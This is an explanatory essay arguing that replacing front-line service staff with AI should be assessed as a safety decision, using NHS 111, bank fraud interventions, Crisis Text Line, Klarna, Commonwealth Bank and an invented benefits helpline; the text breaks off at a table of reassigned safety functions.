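# Replacing Human Services with AI as a Safety Decision

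## What people on the front line of a service do

Front-line staff deal directly with the people an organisation serves. They include helpline advisers, bank counter clerks, caseworkers who decide benefit claims, and moderators who review posts that users have reported. Organisations are now handing much of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Managers, unions and politicians mostly debate the effect on cost and jobs, but the change can also affect safety. Front-line staff sometimes prevent serious harm in the course of work that their employers value for other reasons, and sometimes they cause harm themselves. Whether AI makes a service safer or more dangerous therefore depends first on what harm its staff were preventing or causing.

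### One call through the tiers

Most large services divide their staff into human tiers, groups that each handle one stage of the service. The first tier takes every case and settles the simple ones. Specialists take the cases it cannot settle, supervisors authorise exceptions, and appeal or complaints officers review disputed decisions. The escalation path is the route a case takes to someone with more skill or authority.

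Britain's National Health Service runs NHS 111, a free 24-hour telephone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. Suppose a parent rings at nine in the evening about a two-year-old with a headache. A health adviser without clinical training answers and works through a decision-support program called NHS Pathways. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* describes the program as linked sets of questions, one for each group of symptoms. The adviser keeps asking questions until the answers point to something the program cannot safely rule out. The point at which the questions stop determines the "disposition", meaning the kind of care the child needs and how soon.

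If the case is complex, the adviser transfers the call to a nurse or paramedic, or arranges for one to ring back. The clinician uses the same program but may depart from it. The adviser or clinician then recommends that the parent care for the child at home, see a family doctor, or go to an emergency department. In the most urgent cases, the adviser contacts the ambulance service directly. If the advice turns out badly, the parent can complain, and someone at the service has to review the call and explain it.

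Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, analysed 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017, about a quarter of which involved a clinician. Clinicians recommended home care in 31% of their calls, compared with 0.9% for advisers working alone. Clinicians also seem to have judged more accurately which children needed hospital care. Children they sent to an emergency department were more likely to need admission, and children they kept at home were less likely to enter hospital by another route within a week. The study is observational, so some of the gap may reflect which calls the advisers passed on, but the figures still suggest that the two groups were doing different jobs.

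Other services divide work between tiers differently. *We can't do without it* describes the medical helpline of Denmark's capital region, where nurses answer calls first and handle about 80% of roughly a million a year, while physicians handle the rest.

### The counted task and the rest of the job

Every tier has a counted task, which is the work that managers record and compare, such as calls answered, posts reviewed or claims closed. While doing this work, staff may also perform safety functions, which are anything a service does that prevents or limits serious harm, whether or not it appears in a job description.

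UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the banking trade body's yearly account of fraud in Britain, gives a clear example from a bank branch. In April 2025 two customers came back to their branch because a roofing company, which they had already paid £16,000 for guttering, wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both occupants on suspicion of fraud. Nothing was wrong with the second payment purely as a transaction, since the customers had come to their own bank about their own money, but the employee noticed danger and passed the case to someone with the power to act.

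The call went through the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to recognise customers whom a criminal may have targeted. Banks had counter staff long before the scheme began in October 2016, a date recorded in Action Fraud's *100 million of fraud stopped through bank branch rapid response scheme*. In 2025 staff made 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme. These led to 136 arrests and, by the industry's count, stopped £58.8 million from reaching criminals, or about £4,900 a call. That sum is modest beside the £1.28 billion that criminals stole through payment fraud in the same year, and the figures do not show how many victims staff failed to notice.

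Staff may also notice a pattern that no single case would reveal. *In Memoriam* (2016), an obituary of Sandy Ford, describes an example from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency. Ford filled doctors' requests for drugs they could not otherwise get in the United States. One was pentamidine, which treated a rare pneumonia that occurred mainly in children with immune deficiencies and in adults on drugs that suppress immunity. Early in 1981 Ford noticed an increase in requests, and that they were for adult men. A New York physician asked for a second course for one patient, which had never happened before. Two weeks later another described five men who had both the pneumonia and a rare cancer. Ford told a supervisor, and this became one of the first alerts to the AIDS epidemic. Doctors in several cities were seeing such patients at the same time, so the epidemic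 would have come to light without Ford. But Ford could see the increase because the requests came to one person from all over the country, even though looking for epidemics was not part of the job.

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of why such workers have room to act. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Together, their decisions become the policy that citizens experience. Lipsky argued that managers cannot eliminate this discretion with written instructions, because many situations are too complicated and many call for a response to the particular person. Where rules are voluminous and contradictory, staff also have to choose which to apply. Some later writers held that budgets, procedures and surveillance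 had since ended front-line discretion. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* contrasts this view with Lipsky's doubts about how far managers' control reaches. Lipsky's account allows for discretion to vary. A police officer on traffic duty has little, and by the same measure an NHS 111 adviser has less than the clinician one tier up.

Discretion includes bending a rule that would do harm. In Lipsky's example, American veterans' hospitals could not treat outpatients, so a veteran who needed treatment but no bed would have had to go without or take a bed from someone else. Doctors were allowed to see patients before a planned admission, for blood tests and the like, and they used this "pre-admission" category for many veterans who never entered the hospital. Lipsky inferred that they did this to provide outpatient care, because many of these patients moved to an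 official outpatient programme when one hospital started one. In its first five months, the number of "pre-admission" patients fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved straight from the old category to the new one.

Staff also answer for the result, at least initially. Lipsky thought it a defining feature of the work that the person who decides must deal with the client's reaction. Full accountability requires an identifiable person or body to explain the decision, be able to correct it and bear consequences for it. A junior official may meet only part of that standard, but an official who contacts someone about a discrepancy can still hear the explanation and drop the matter. According to Sanders (2023), in *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, Australian compliance officers could do this before the government automated its pursuit of welfare debts.

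Little of this work shows up in managers' statistics. Lipsky pointed out that arrests per month or cases closed don't show whether the officer or social worker acted fairly or sensibly. Arrests may rise because policing improved, crime increased or a patrol route changed. Measurement also changes how people work. When one employment agency began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, they favoured clients who were easy to place and neglected the others. An employer who rewards only the task it counts may therefore have weakened the safety functions long before it introduces AI.

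### Defences that nobody designed

Safety researchers can describe what these functions contribute using the psychologist James Reason's model of a hazardous system as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes each slice as a layer of defence, which may consist of engineered protections such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people, or procedures. Every layer has holes that open, close and move, and harm occurs when the holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard through. The holes come partly from "active failures", the slips and violations of people doing the work, and partly from "latent conditions", such as understaffing or unworkable procedures, which managers and designers create and which may lie dormant for years. The model took about a decade to develop, and *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reviews its history and its critics' objections.

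If three layers each miss one dangerous case in ten, independently of one another, one case in a thousand gets past all three. Removing one layer lets ten times as many through, or one in a hundred. Real layers are seldom independent, because understaffing can weaken several at once. When that happens, more than one case in a thousand gets past all three.

Reason's examples of people who act as a layer of defence are surgeons, anaesthetists, pilots and control room operators, whose contribution to safety is well known. The CDC had put Sandy Ford at her desk to send out medicines, and banks put clerks at counters to serve customers, but they also became defences because of what they could see from those positions. An organisation that listed its safeguards would probably leave them out, and their successes would do little to reveal the omission. Reason wrote that in organisations that run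 dangerous operations with few accidents, people keep things safe by making timely adjustments, and that "successful outcomes rarely call attention to themselves".

### What staff get wrong

People also fall short at this work, sometimes badly. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* found that staff at Dutch out-of-hours medical centres asked callers so few of the obligatory questions that their advice to stay at home, even when it was right, was an educated guess. The paper suggested decision-support software as a possible remedy. The demands of the job make such lapses more likely. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* describes operators who must decide under time pressure while they use the software, consult health records and document the call, which can make them less attentive to the caller.

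Evidence conflicts on whether staff also get worse as they tire. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* cites research in which nurses made more cautious triage decisions as they grew fatigued, and a survey in which 77% of British family doctors took no rest breaks during clinic sessions. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more strictly on Sweden's national medical advice line, with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. It compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started the afternoon shift, while both groups were taking calls, and it compared calls before and after breaks. Tired nurses did not give higher urgency ratings or fall back on their habitual answer. The data were more than 22 times as probable under no effect of fatigue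 as under the predicted effect. The study does not rule out weaker or more local effects, and it measured how judgments shifted, not whether they were correct.

The evidence of discrimination is clearer. In an experiment reported by Montag, an economist at Charles University in Prague, Czech officials treated Roma worse when they first asked about unemployment benefit, partly out of ethnic hostility and partly out of prejudice against poorer people. Lipsky described something similar in Boston, where the housing authority adopted a rule in 1968 meant to integrate its projects racially by taking the choice of project away from staff. Employees who wanted to protect their usual clientele, elderly and poor white tenants, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. The veterans' doctors used the same freedom to treat patients who needed care,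 so an organisation that removes it will stop both the discrimination and the help. Discrimination can also be reduced in other ways: *Interventions to reduce bureaucratic discrimination* (Thomann, James and Deruelle, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and found three types of intervention reliably effective, including outreach to clients.

Sometimes no clinician comes to the phone. Lewis and colleagues had to set aside 2,303 calls about children, roughly one in four hundred, in which the adviser had said that the caller should speak to a clinician but no record showed that they did. Some of these conversations may have happened without being recorded. Where they did not happen, the second tier protected no one, and an AI system that answered would not have needed to be very good to improve on it.

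### Labour decisions and safety decisions

A labour decision determines who does a piece of work, how many people do it and on what terms. A safety decision changes the risk of serious harm enough that the people making it should first weigh evidence about that risk. A single decision can be both, because a choice about who does the work can also change the risk that much.

Regulators of dangerous industries have long treated staffing this way. In 1992 fires killed five employees at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, northern England, while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained unstable sludge. A recent reorganisation had left the cleaning to inexperienced team leaders under an overworked area manager. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a 2003 guidance sheet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, cites the case to show that employers should assess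 the risks of job cuts, outsourcing and restructuring as thoroughly as those of new machinery, even when the motive is commercial. It tells employers to list each person's duties, including those outside the daily job, such as a role in emergencies, and to check that someone in the new organisation will take on each one. It also warns that unrecorded knowledge and informal working relationships can disappear when staff leave. It adds that reorganisation is often a chance to improve safety.

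HSE wrote this for oil, gas and chemical sites, railways and nuclear plants. Call centres are much less dangerous, so the reasoning applies only where their staff perform important safety functions. Replacing people who read out opening hours with a machine is almost entirely a labour decision. But the number of clinicians on NHS 111 affects which children go to hospital, even if a manager sets it based only on payroll. Lewis and colleagues call for an analysis that weighs the gains in emergency care against the cost and scarcity of clinical staff.

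## Replacing a human tier and supplementing one

AI can replace the people at one stage of a service such as NHS 111, or it can supplement them. It replaces them when it takes over the stage and they are no longer there to handle cases, as when a program takes the health adviser's place and directly advises the parent of a sick two-year-old. It supplements them when it helps with the stage but they still handle cases and can overrule it, as when a program shows the same advice to a nurse, who then decides what to tell the parent.

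An AI supplements a human tier if, when the AI gets a case wrong, there is a person who would normally see that case, has time to look at it and may overrule the AI. Otherwise the AI has replaced the tier, even if the staff are still on the payroll. An auditor who samples one case in a thousand a month later fails this test because they would not normally see the case. A clerk who sees that an answer is wrong but has no means of changing it also fails. This test is a better guide than job titles or company announcements, because almost any company can point to an employee who works with the AI in some way.

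The test shows what evidence an organisation needs. An organisation that supplements a person with AI needs evidence of how well the two work together, while one that replaces the person needs evidence of how well the AI works alone, including in cases where a person used to step in. The test does not show which arrangement is safer. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, a supplement is an attempt to have two layers where there was one, while a replacement swaps one layer for another that may have fewer holes.

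### Arrangements that are hard to classify

Many services let AI answer first and offer a person on request. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. A chatbot looks up the customer's orders and proposes a solution from a fixed set, and a human agent can take over in the same window if that fails. No staff member sees a chat that ends with the chatbot, so the chatbot has replaced the first tier and customers have to catch its mistakes themselves. Someone waiting for a refund will soon notice that it hasn't arrived and can ask for a person, but someone whom a medical chatbot has wrongly told that a symptom can wait may have no reason to ask.

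When AI ranks a queue and people answer it, the AI supplements the work of answering, because whoever picks up a case can see if it is more urgent than its rank implied. But nobody notices a ranking error until the case reaches the front, after the delay has already happened. If staff used to scan the queue themselves, the AI has replaced them in that part of the work.

A reviewer who approves 300 AI outputs an hour is formally in charge of all of them but has only 12 seconds for each. That may be enough time to check whether a photograph shows a weapon, but not to check a disputed benefit claim. If a proper check takes a minute, the reviewer can do 60 an hour, and the AI has in effect replaced the reviewer for the other 240 cases. Even a reviewer with enough time may stop looking closely, since people tend to put in less effort as a tool gets better.

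Replacement can also happen without anyone deciding on it, if an employer introduces AI as an aid and then leaves posts empty when people resign. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, has put natural turnover in "a company like ours" at 15–20% a year, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*. At that rate, a team of 100 would shrink to between 51 and 61 in three years. If the number of cases stayed the same, the remaining staff would have less and less time to review the AI's work, and at some point the supplement would become a replacement. An employer that applied the test only at launch would miss this.

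AI that answers at hours when nobody used to answer neither replaces nor supplements a human tier, because there was none at those hours. Nobody will see its errors, but the fair comparison is with an unanswered phone. Whether callers are better off depends on what they would have done without it. Some would have waited until morning, and others would have gone to an emergency department, perhaps rightly. Adding an overnight chatbot is therefore different from closing a staffed line, as the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, did with its helpline in 2023. But the overnight service becomes part of a replacement if managers later use it to justify cutting the daytime staff.

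### Suggestions for customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in front-line work, examines a tool that supplemented human workers. The study took place at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat in sessions of about 40 minutes. The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant read each chat as it happened, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

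The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget capped the number of users. Agents in the same team therefore got it at different times. This let the economists compare how each agent's work changed after getting the tool with how other agents' work changed over the same months without it, adjusting for experience. They had data on 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the tool. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot and several other checks gave similar results.

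Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour, an increase of 0.3 on a base of about two. Nearly all of the gain went to weaker and newer staff. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while neither the most skilled fifth nor agents with more than a year's experience became significantly more productive. Agents two months into the job with the tool did as well as those more than six months in without it. On average, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in the share of problems solved or in customer satisfaction, though both fell slightly among the best agents.

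After the tool arrived, the share of chats in which customers asked for a manager also fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% to about 4.5%. The economists read this as a sign that customers had more confidence in the agents, which fits the friendlier tone of customers' messages. They had no data on how many cases actually went to a manager, so they could not check whether every case that needed a manager reached one.

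The study cannot show that an AI which improves agents' work this much could replace them. Agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they received. Some of those they ignored were probably fine and others wrong, but customers never received them, so nobody knows how the AI would have done alone. When the system had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion and the agent answered unaided. A replacement would have to answer such questions itself or pass them to someone. Most of the benefit also came from bringing novices closer to the standard of experts, so a service without novices would not get it.

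When the tool stopped working, the agents carried on, and those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced. They seem to have learned from it, although outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise. If the tool had replaced the agents, customers would have had nobody to help them during an outage.

None of this counts against replacement either. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models of 2026, and a person's involvement does not always improve the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Finding out whether a current model could safely run a support line would take a trial in which the model ran one. The trial would also need to look for serious harm, which resolutions per hour and satisfaction surveys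 are not designed to detect.

Newer evidence from Taobao suggests that customer satisfaction may be a poor guide even to ordinary quality. Alibaba randomly gave some of its human agents an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and drafted solutions, and agents were again free to ignore it. Ni and colleagues found that agents who used it worked faster and received higher ratings, but customers were as likely as before to return within three days with the same problem.

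The agents whose previous ratings were in the top fifth did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. These agents handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each one, which may have disrupted the conversations. An aid can raise average performance while making the best people worse, which matters for any service that relies on them for difficult cases.

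### Ranking a crisis line's queue

Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, uses AI before a conversation starts. When it opened in 2013, counsellors read all the messages in the queue and chose by instinct whom to answer first. Bob Filbin, the charity's chief data scientist, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was slow. The charity then had an algorithm rank the queue by severity. In an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, described three levels of help: the algorithm, a volunteer counsellor with about 30 hours of training, and a paid supervisor.

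The charity trained a later version of the algorithm to predict, from the first few messages of past conversations, the risk ratings that counsellors had given afterwards. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports a test of this version on more than 45,000 new conversations. The new version distinguished texters at imminent risk from others with 90.2% accuracy. It raised 52% fewer false alarms than the earlier version and its miss rate was 13% lower, so for every 100 people at imminent risk whom the earlier version would have missed, it would still have missed about 87.

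A good ranking is most useful when the line is busiest. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes the evening of 1 December 2017, when a popular Instagram post brought in a record number of texters. One texter said they had taken an overdose. The algorithm moved the message to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within an hour. A counsellor who first had to read the whole queue could hardly have replied so quickly. Other texters also benefited, because counsellors no longer spent time sorting messages and waits became shorter.

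A texter whose risk the algorithm underestimates still reaches a counsellor, who can reassess the danger. The ranking therefore supplements counselling, but how well the counsellor protects against its errors depends on the length of the queue. An error might delay the texter by a few minutes on a quiet night, but on a night like the one in December 2017 it could mean a long wait, during which someone in crisis may give up.

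Both this system and the software company's assistant learned from the people they helped, one from counsellors' ratings and the other from the chats of the best agents. If an organisation dismissed those people, it would lose its main source of new examples as well as its check on errors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern. The top agents in their study followed more suggestions over time, so they might supply fewer original answers for later versions to learn from.

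### Klarna

In February 2024, Klarna, which lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched an AI assistant, built with OpenAI's models, that dealt directly with customers. OpenAI's *Klarna*, the supplier's own account of the project, reports that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. They made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

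Direct Selling News noted at the time that customers could still choose a live agent. Klarna had replaced the first tier with AI for most chats and kept human agents as the next tier. Most of the agents who lost this work were not Klarna employees. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski later said that Klarna had stopped using some outsourced agents and that their employers had moved them to other clients, so nobody lost a job.

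In May 2025 Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna would recruit people again. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (reprinted in Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a scheme in which workers log in from home when they choose, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped the scheme would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents Klarna still used, and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

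Many headlines overstated this as a failure of AI. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski rejected that reading within days and said Klarna was giving the assistant more work. In November 2025 the company said the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). By 2026 the assistant was handling 80% of customer service chats with no fall in satisfaction, according to WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026), a consultancy report that draws on Klarna's annual report. Klarna now gives easy questions to AI, whose share of the chats has gone up. It has also rebuilt part of its human tier, recruiting some agents from among its own customers.

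If quality did fall, it did not show in the 2024 figures, which covered volume, speed, satisfaction, repeat contacts and profit. A drop in repeat contacts is good evidence that the assistant settled most ordinary questions, and Siemiatkowski has said that many customers only wanted to know whether they had paid. But when most questions are easy, an average can hide what happens to the difficult ones. Suppose that 2% of customers have a serious problem, and that the change to AI lowers their rating from 4.5 to 1.5 on a five-point scale. If all other ratings stay the same, the average falls by only 0.06, which a company could easily mistake for noise. None of the figures on OpenAI's list measures serious harm either, such as a customer who described a fraud in progress and got a standard reply. Investors could get a fair idea of the savings from the announcement, but they could not tell from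 it whether the change was safe.

### Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, made a simpler mistake and corrected it within weeks. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of them were customer service jobs the bank meant to replace with a "voice bot" on its inquiry line. The bot triaged incoming calls, and the bank said it had reduced call volume by 2,000 a week.

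Staff, however, said that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's release *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts. In a statement quoted in Crozier's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (2025), it conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Australian Financial Review reported that the bank also accepted that workloads had increased. Matt Comyn, the chief executive, said that the bank had apologised and that the staff could choose to stay, move to another role or leave with a payment.

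The bank had counted the calls that the bot took away, but it needed to know how much work was left for people. That work can grow even as the bot takes more calls, if demand rises or the remaining calls take longer. The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week also seems a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. It comes to about nine calls per person per working day, which would fill the day only if each call lasted around 45 minutes. A bot is unlikely to have been settling calls that long, though the bank may have had other grounds for the cuts.

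The bank's error was about staffing, and no report suggests that it harmed a customer. The same error would be more serious on a line where people report stolen cards or scams, because long waits there give criminals more time. The error was also easier to correct because the people whose jobs were at risk were still answering calls. They could tell that the bank's account was wrong, and they could stay once it changed its mind. By contrast, Klarna's outsourced agents had already moved to other clients when the company decided it wanted more people.

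### How often firms reverse such cuts

Surveys suggest that reversals are common, but their estimates vary widely. In February 2026, Careerminds, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, polled 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that 32.7% of organisations that had cut jobs because of AI had since refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half, about two-thirds in all. According to TechSpot, some other studies found that only about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or said they regretted the decision.

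The numbers may differ partly because some questions asked about regretting a cut, others about rehiring one person, and others about refilling most of the posts. The firms behind the most widely reported numbers sell staffing services or advice to employers, and some of the numbers are forecasts. Forrester, a research and advisory company, predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. To measure how often firms reverse these cuts, independent researchers would need to follow a defined group of firms from the day of the cut and count both those that reversed it and those that did not.

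Even a reliable rehiring rate would be weak evidence about safety, because employers refill posts for many reasons, including growth and disappointing savings. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a survey by Gartner, another advisory firm, in which 80% of companies had cut staff, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. Some employers seem to have rehired because service suffered. Keith Spencer, a careers expert at the job site FlexJobs, told The Washington Times (2026) that smaller teams had sometimes struggled to maintain quality and oversight. But a firm can respond only to problems it notices, and when it removes front-line staff, it loses some of the people who would have noticed them.

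## The argument that replacement is a safety decision

An organisation that may not notice harm once its front-line staff have gone has good reason to look for the danger beforehand. The argument that it ought to do so has four premises:

1. A human tier performs safety functions besides its counted task.
2. Replacement removes these functions unless something else supplies them.
3. The measures that managers usually watch, such as cost per contact, containment rate and average accuracy, do not show whether anything else supplies them.
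4. The loss of these functions can cause serious harm.

If all four are true of a service, its managers should gather evidence about safety and make someone answerable for it before the staff leave. The conclusion does not favour people over AI, since the evidence may show that the AI is safer.

An invented helpline for people who claim housing and disability benefits shows how the premises work. It receives 300,000 calls a year, and its 30 advisers answer 180,000 of them. Most callers want to know when a payment will arrive, but one in 500 is in urgent danger. These callers may have no food, face eviction that week or mention suicide. When they get through, advisers notice the danger four times out of five and find someone who can help, but managers count only the calls answered.

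If the agency that runs the line brings in AI, the AI may do this work as well as the advisers or better. The agency could also give the work to another team. But it can't plan for either option unless it knows the advisers were doing this work.

The usual measures would not reveal a failure. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the caller got help. Someone who mentions eviction, hears a payment date and hangs up raises the rate. An AI that mishandled every urgent call and got all the others right would be 99.8% accurate. Cost per contact would probably fall, because finding someone an emergency bed takes time. Some organisations do measure their safety functions. British banks, for example, count the emergency calls that branch staff make. For these organisations, the premise about measurement is at least partly false.

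It is harder to establish how often losing such a function causes serious harm. There is usually a record when an adviser gets someone to hospital, but if nobody notices the danger, there may be nothing to show that the call mattered. The argument depends only on a realistic possibility of serious harm, which is enough to justify looking for evidence without assuming what that evidence will show.

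### How hazardous industries treat staff cuts

HSE's guidance on job cuts and restructuring, which cites the Castleford fires, belongs to a discipline called management of organisational change. The discipline exists because companies usually analyse such changes less thoroughly than changes to plant or processes, according to HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?*

One reason is that the harm can take years to appear. A site that cuts its specialist engineers may notice nothing until an unusual problem arises two years later. The Energy Institute, the energy industry's professional body, gives this example in its guide *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020). Managers who assess only the routine workload will miss the risk. They may also dismiss warnings because nobody can prove harm soon after the change.

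The guide describes several accidents that followed cuts. In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, near Melbourne, killed two workers and injured eight. Over the previous five years, the company had reduced supervisors and associated staff from 25 to 17 and maintenance staff from 67 to 58. It had also moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne. It did not assess the risks of either change. The Royal Commission that investigated found it hard to say how much this failure contributed to the explosion, but thought that an assessment might have exposed weaknesses in operators' knowledge and training.

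An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that BP had assessed the safety effects of a series of reorganisations only informally. It did analyse some changes, but it did not act effectively on the findings, and an assessment doesn't protect anyone if managers are unwilling to change the plan.

Legal requirements for such assessments vary. HSE's 2003 information sheet is advisory, although employers have general legal duties to assess risk. Nuclear operators face a stricter rule, Licence Condition 36, which HSE described as requiring them to submit the most significant organisational changes to the regulator for agreement beforehand and show that they would keep the risks under control. The regime is still in force. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now oversees these plants, and its *Organisational change* (2024) is the current guide for its inspectors.

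A helpline does not need a nuclear operator's procedures. The Energy Institute accepts that companies in low-hazard sectors may "wait and see" when only business risks are at stake. But AI makes a helpline a little more like an industrial plant, because one system that answers every call can make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas thirty advisers make different mistakes. This problem is called correlated error. Using one system also has an advantage, because a single correction can improve every later call.

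### Whether every staffing cut becomes a safety matter

If staff prevent harm in ways that nobody wrote down, almost any layoff might endanger someone. An employer could reasonably object that it would then need an inquiry before cutting any job.

HSE's solution is to consider every organisational change but match the effort to the scale of the hazard and the complexity of the change. More dangerous changes need approval from more senior managers. For a service, a manager could start by asking whether the staff ever deal with someone in serious danger, and whether anyone else would notice if the staff did not. The benefits helpline would need a proper review, while a line that gives out opening hours would need a few minutes' thought.

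The Energy Institute warns that this screening can go wrong if companies label a change as minor and give it to someone without the authority to deal with its risks. For instance, a team leader who must merge two jobs may have no power to ask whether the site needs two people qualified to do them. Someone outside the project should therefore check how managers have classified the change.

The objection is right that the argument isn't specific to AI. If the agency dismissed ten advisers and put nothing in their place, callers would probably be worse off than with a good AI, and that decision would need evidence too. But a worrying result doesn't oblige an employer to keep all its staff. HSE commissioned a method for identifying when too few people are running a process at a chemical site. A site that fails the assessment may have remedies other than hiring, and the 2003 information sheet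 lists increased automation as a possible one.

### People who never get through

The benefits helpline leaves 120,000 calls a year unanswered, and even crisis lines miss some calls. The unmet-need argument for replacement is that comparing AI only with an attentive adviser ignores the callers who reach nobody.

If one call in 500 is urgent, and each person in danger rings once, 600 people in danger ring the benefits helpline every year. Advisers answer 360 of them and notice the danger in 288 cases. An AI that answered every call but detected only 60% of the dangers would find 360 people, 72 more than the advisers. The table compares these results with those of a better AI, and of an arrangement in which AI takes only the calls that advisers cannot.

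| Who answers | People found if AI detects 60% of dangers | People found if AI detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers only | 288 | 288 |
| AI only | 360 | 540 |
| Advisers first, AI for the rest | 432 | 504 |

So an AI that is worse than an adviser on each call can still make the service safer, but the agency would do best to keep its advisers and add the AI. Unmet need is a strong argument for introducing AI, but it supports removing people only if the AI is also better than they are, or if the agency cannot afford both. Money matters to safety because savings on simple calls might pay for more emergency housing officers.

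The arithmetic leaves out people who don't seek help elsewhere because the AI reassured them. The agency would need to find out how often this happens before treating every answered call as an improvement.

### Unions and the language of safety

Unions have an interest in presenting job cuts as dangerous, and they seek laws as well as concessions from employers. California's law on access to a human, for example, was union-sponsored. A manager may suspect that a union's sudden concern for vulnerable customers is really concern for its members' jobs.

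Workers who warn that replacing them is unsafe may be protecting their jobs and still be right. At Commonwealth Bank the union was defending jobs, but it was also right about the workload, because its members were taking the calls. HSE tells employers to look for "serious issues hidden among all the natural concerns and complaints". An employer can do this by asking for details. An adviser who says the job saves lives should be able to describe some of the calls, and the agency can check them against its records.

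Managers have interests of their own. HSE mentions enthusiasm for a plan and pressure on budgets as reasons why they lose objectivity, and recommends that independent experts review the assessment. If a fair trial shows that callers are safer with the AI, a union that has used the safety argument can still argue that its members need work or deserve compensation, but it can no longer cite safety as a reason to keep the advisers on the phones.

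### When keeping people is the more dangerous choice

If the AI detects 90% of the dangers, it will find 540 people a year on its own, compared with 288 for the advisers. An agency that kept its present arrangement out of caution would leave 252 people in danger whom the AI would have found. Adding the AI only for unanswered calls would find most of these people, but still 36 fewer than if the AI took every call.

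This is the most serious objection to any rule that automatically favours human staff. It does not defeat the argument that replacement is a safety decision, because the same reasoning applies to keeping the staff. A manager who refuses to try AI is also choosing a level of risk, and should have evidence for that choice and answer for its results. The fact that people have always answered the phones is no better as evidence than a containment rate.

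An agency that delays can bring in the AI next year, but one that dismisses its advisers may not be able to get them back. This is a reason to keep replacement reversible for a time, but not to delay it indefinitely, because people in danger are calling every week.

### A review of the benefits helpline

Suppose the agency decides to find out which AI it has. Following HSE's advice to appoint a senior and influential sponsor, it puts its director of operations in charge of the safety review and makes the director answerable for the outcome.

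The director's staff listen to calls for two weeks and read old complaints and incident reports. They also ask advisers for specific times when they did something the script did not require. From this, the staff list the safety functions, each of which needs to be reassigned.

| What advisers do now | New holder | What the agency checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on callers who mention suicide or abuse | AI transfers the call to a duty team | Missed calls, and the team's waiting times at the busiest hours |
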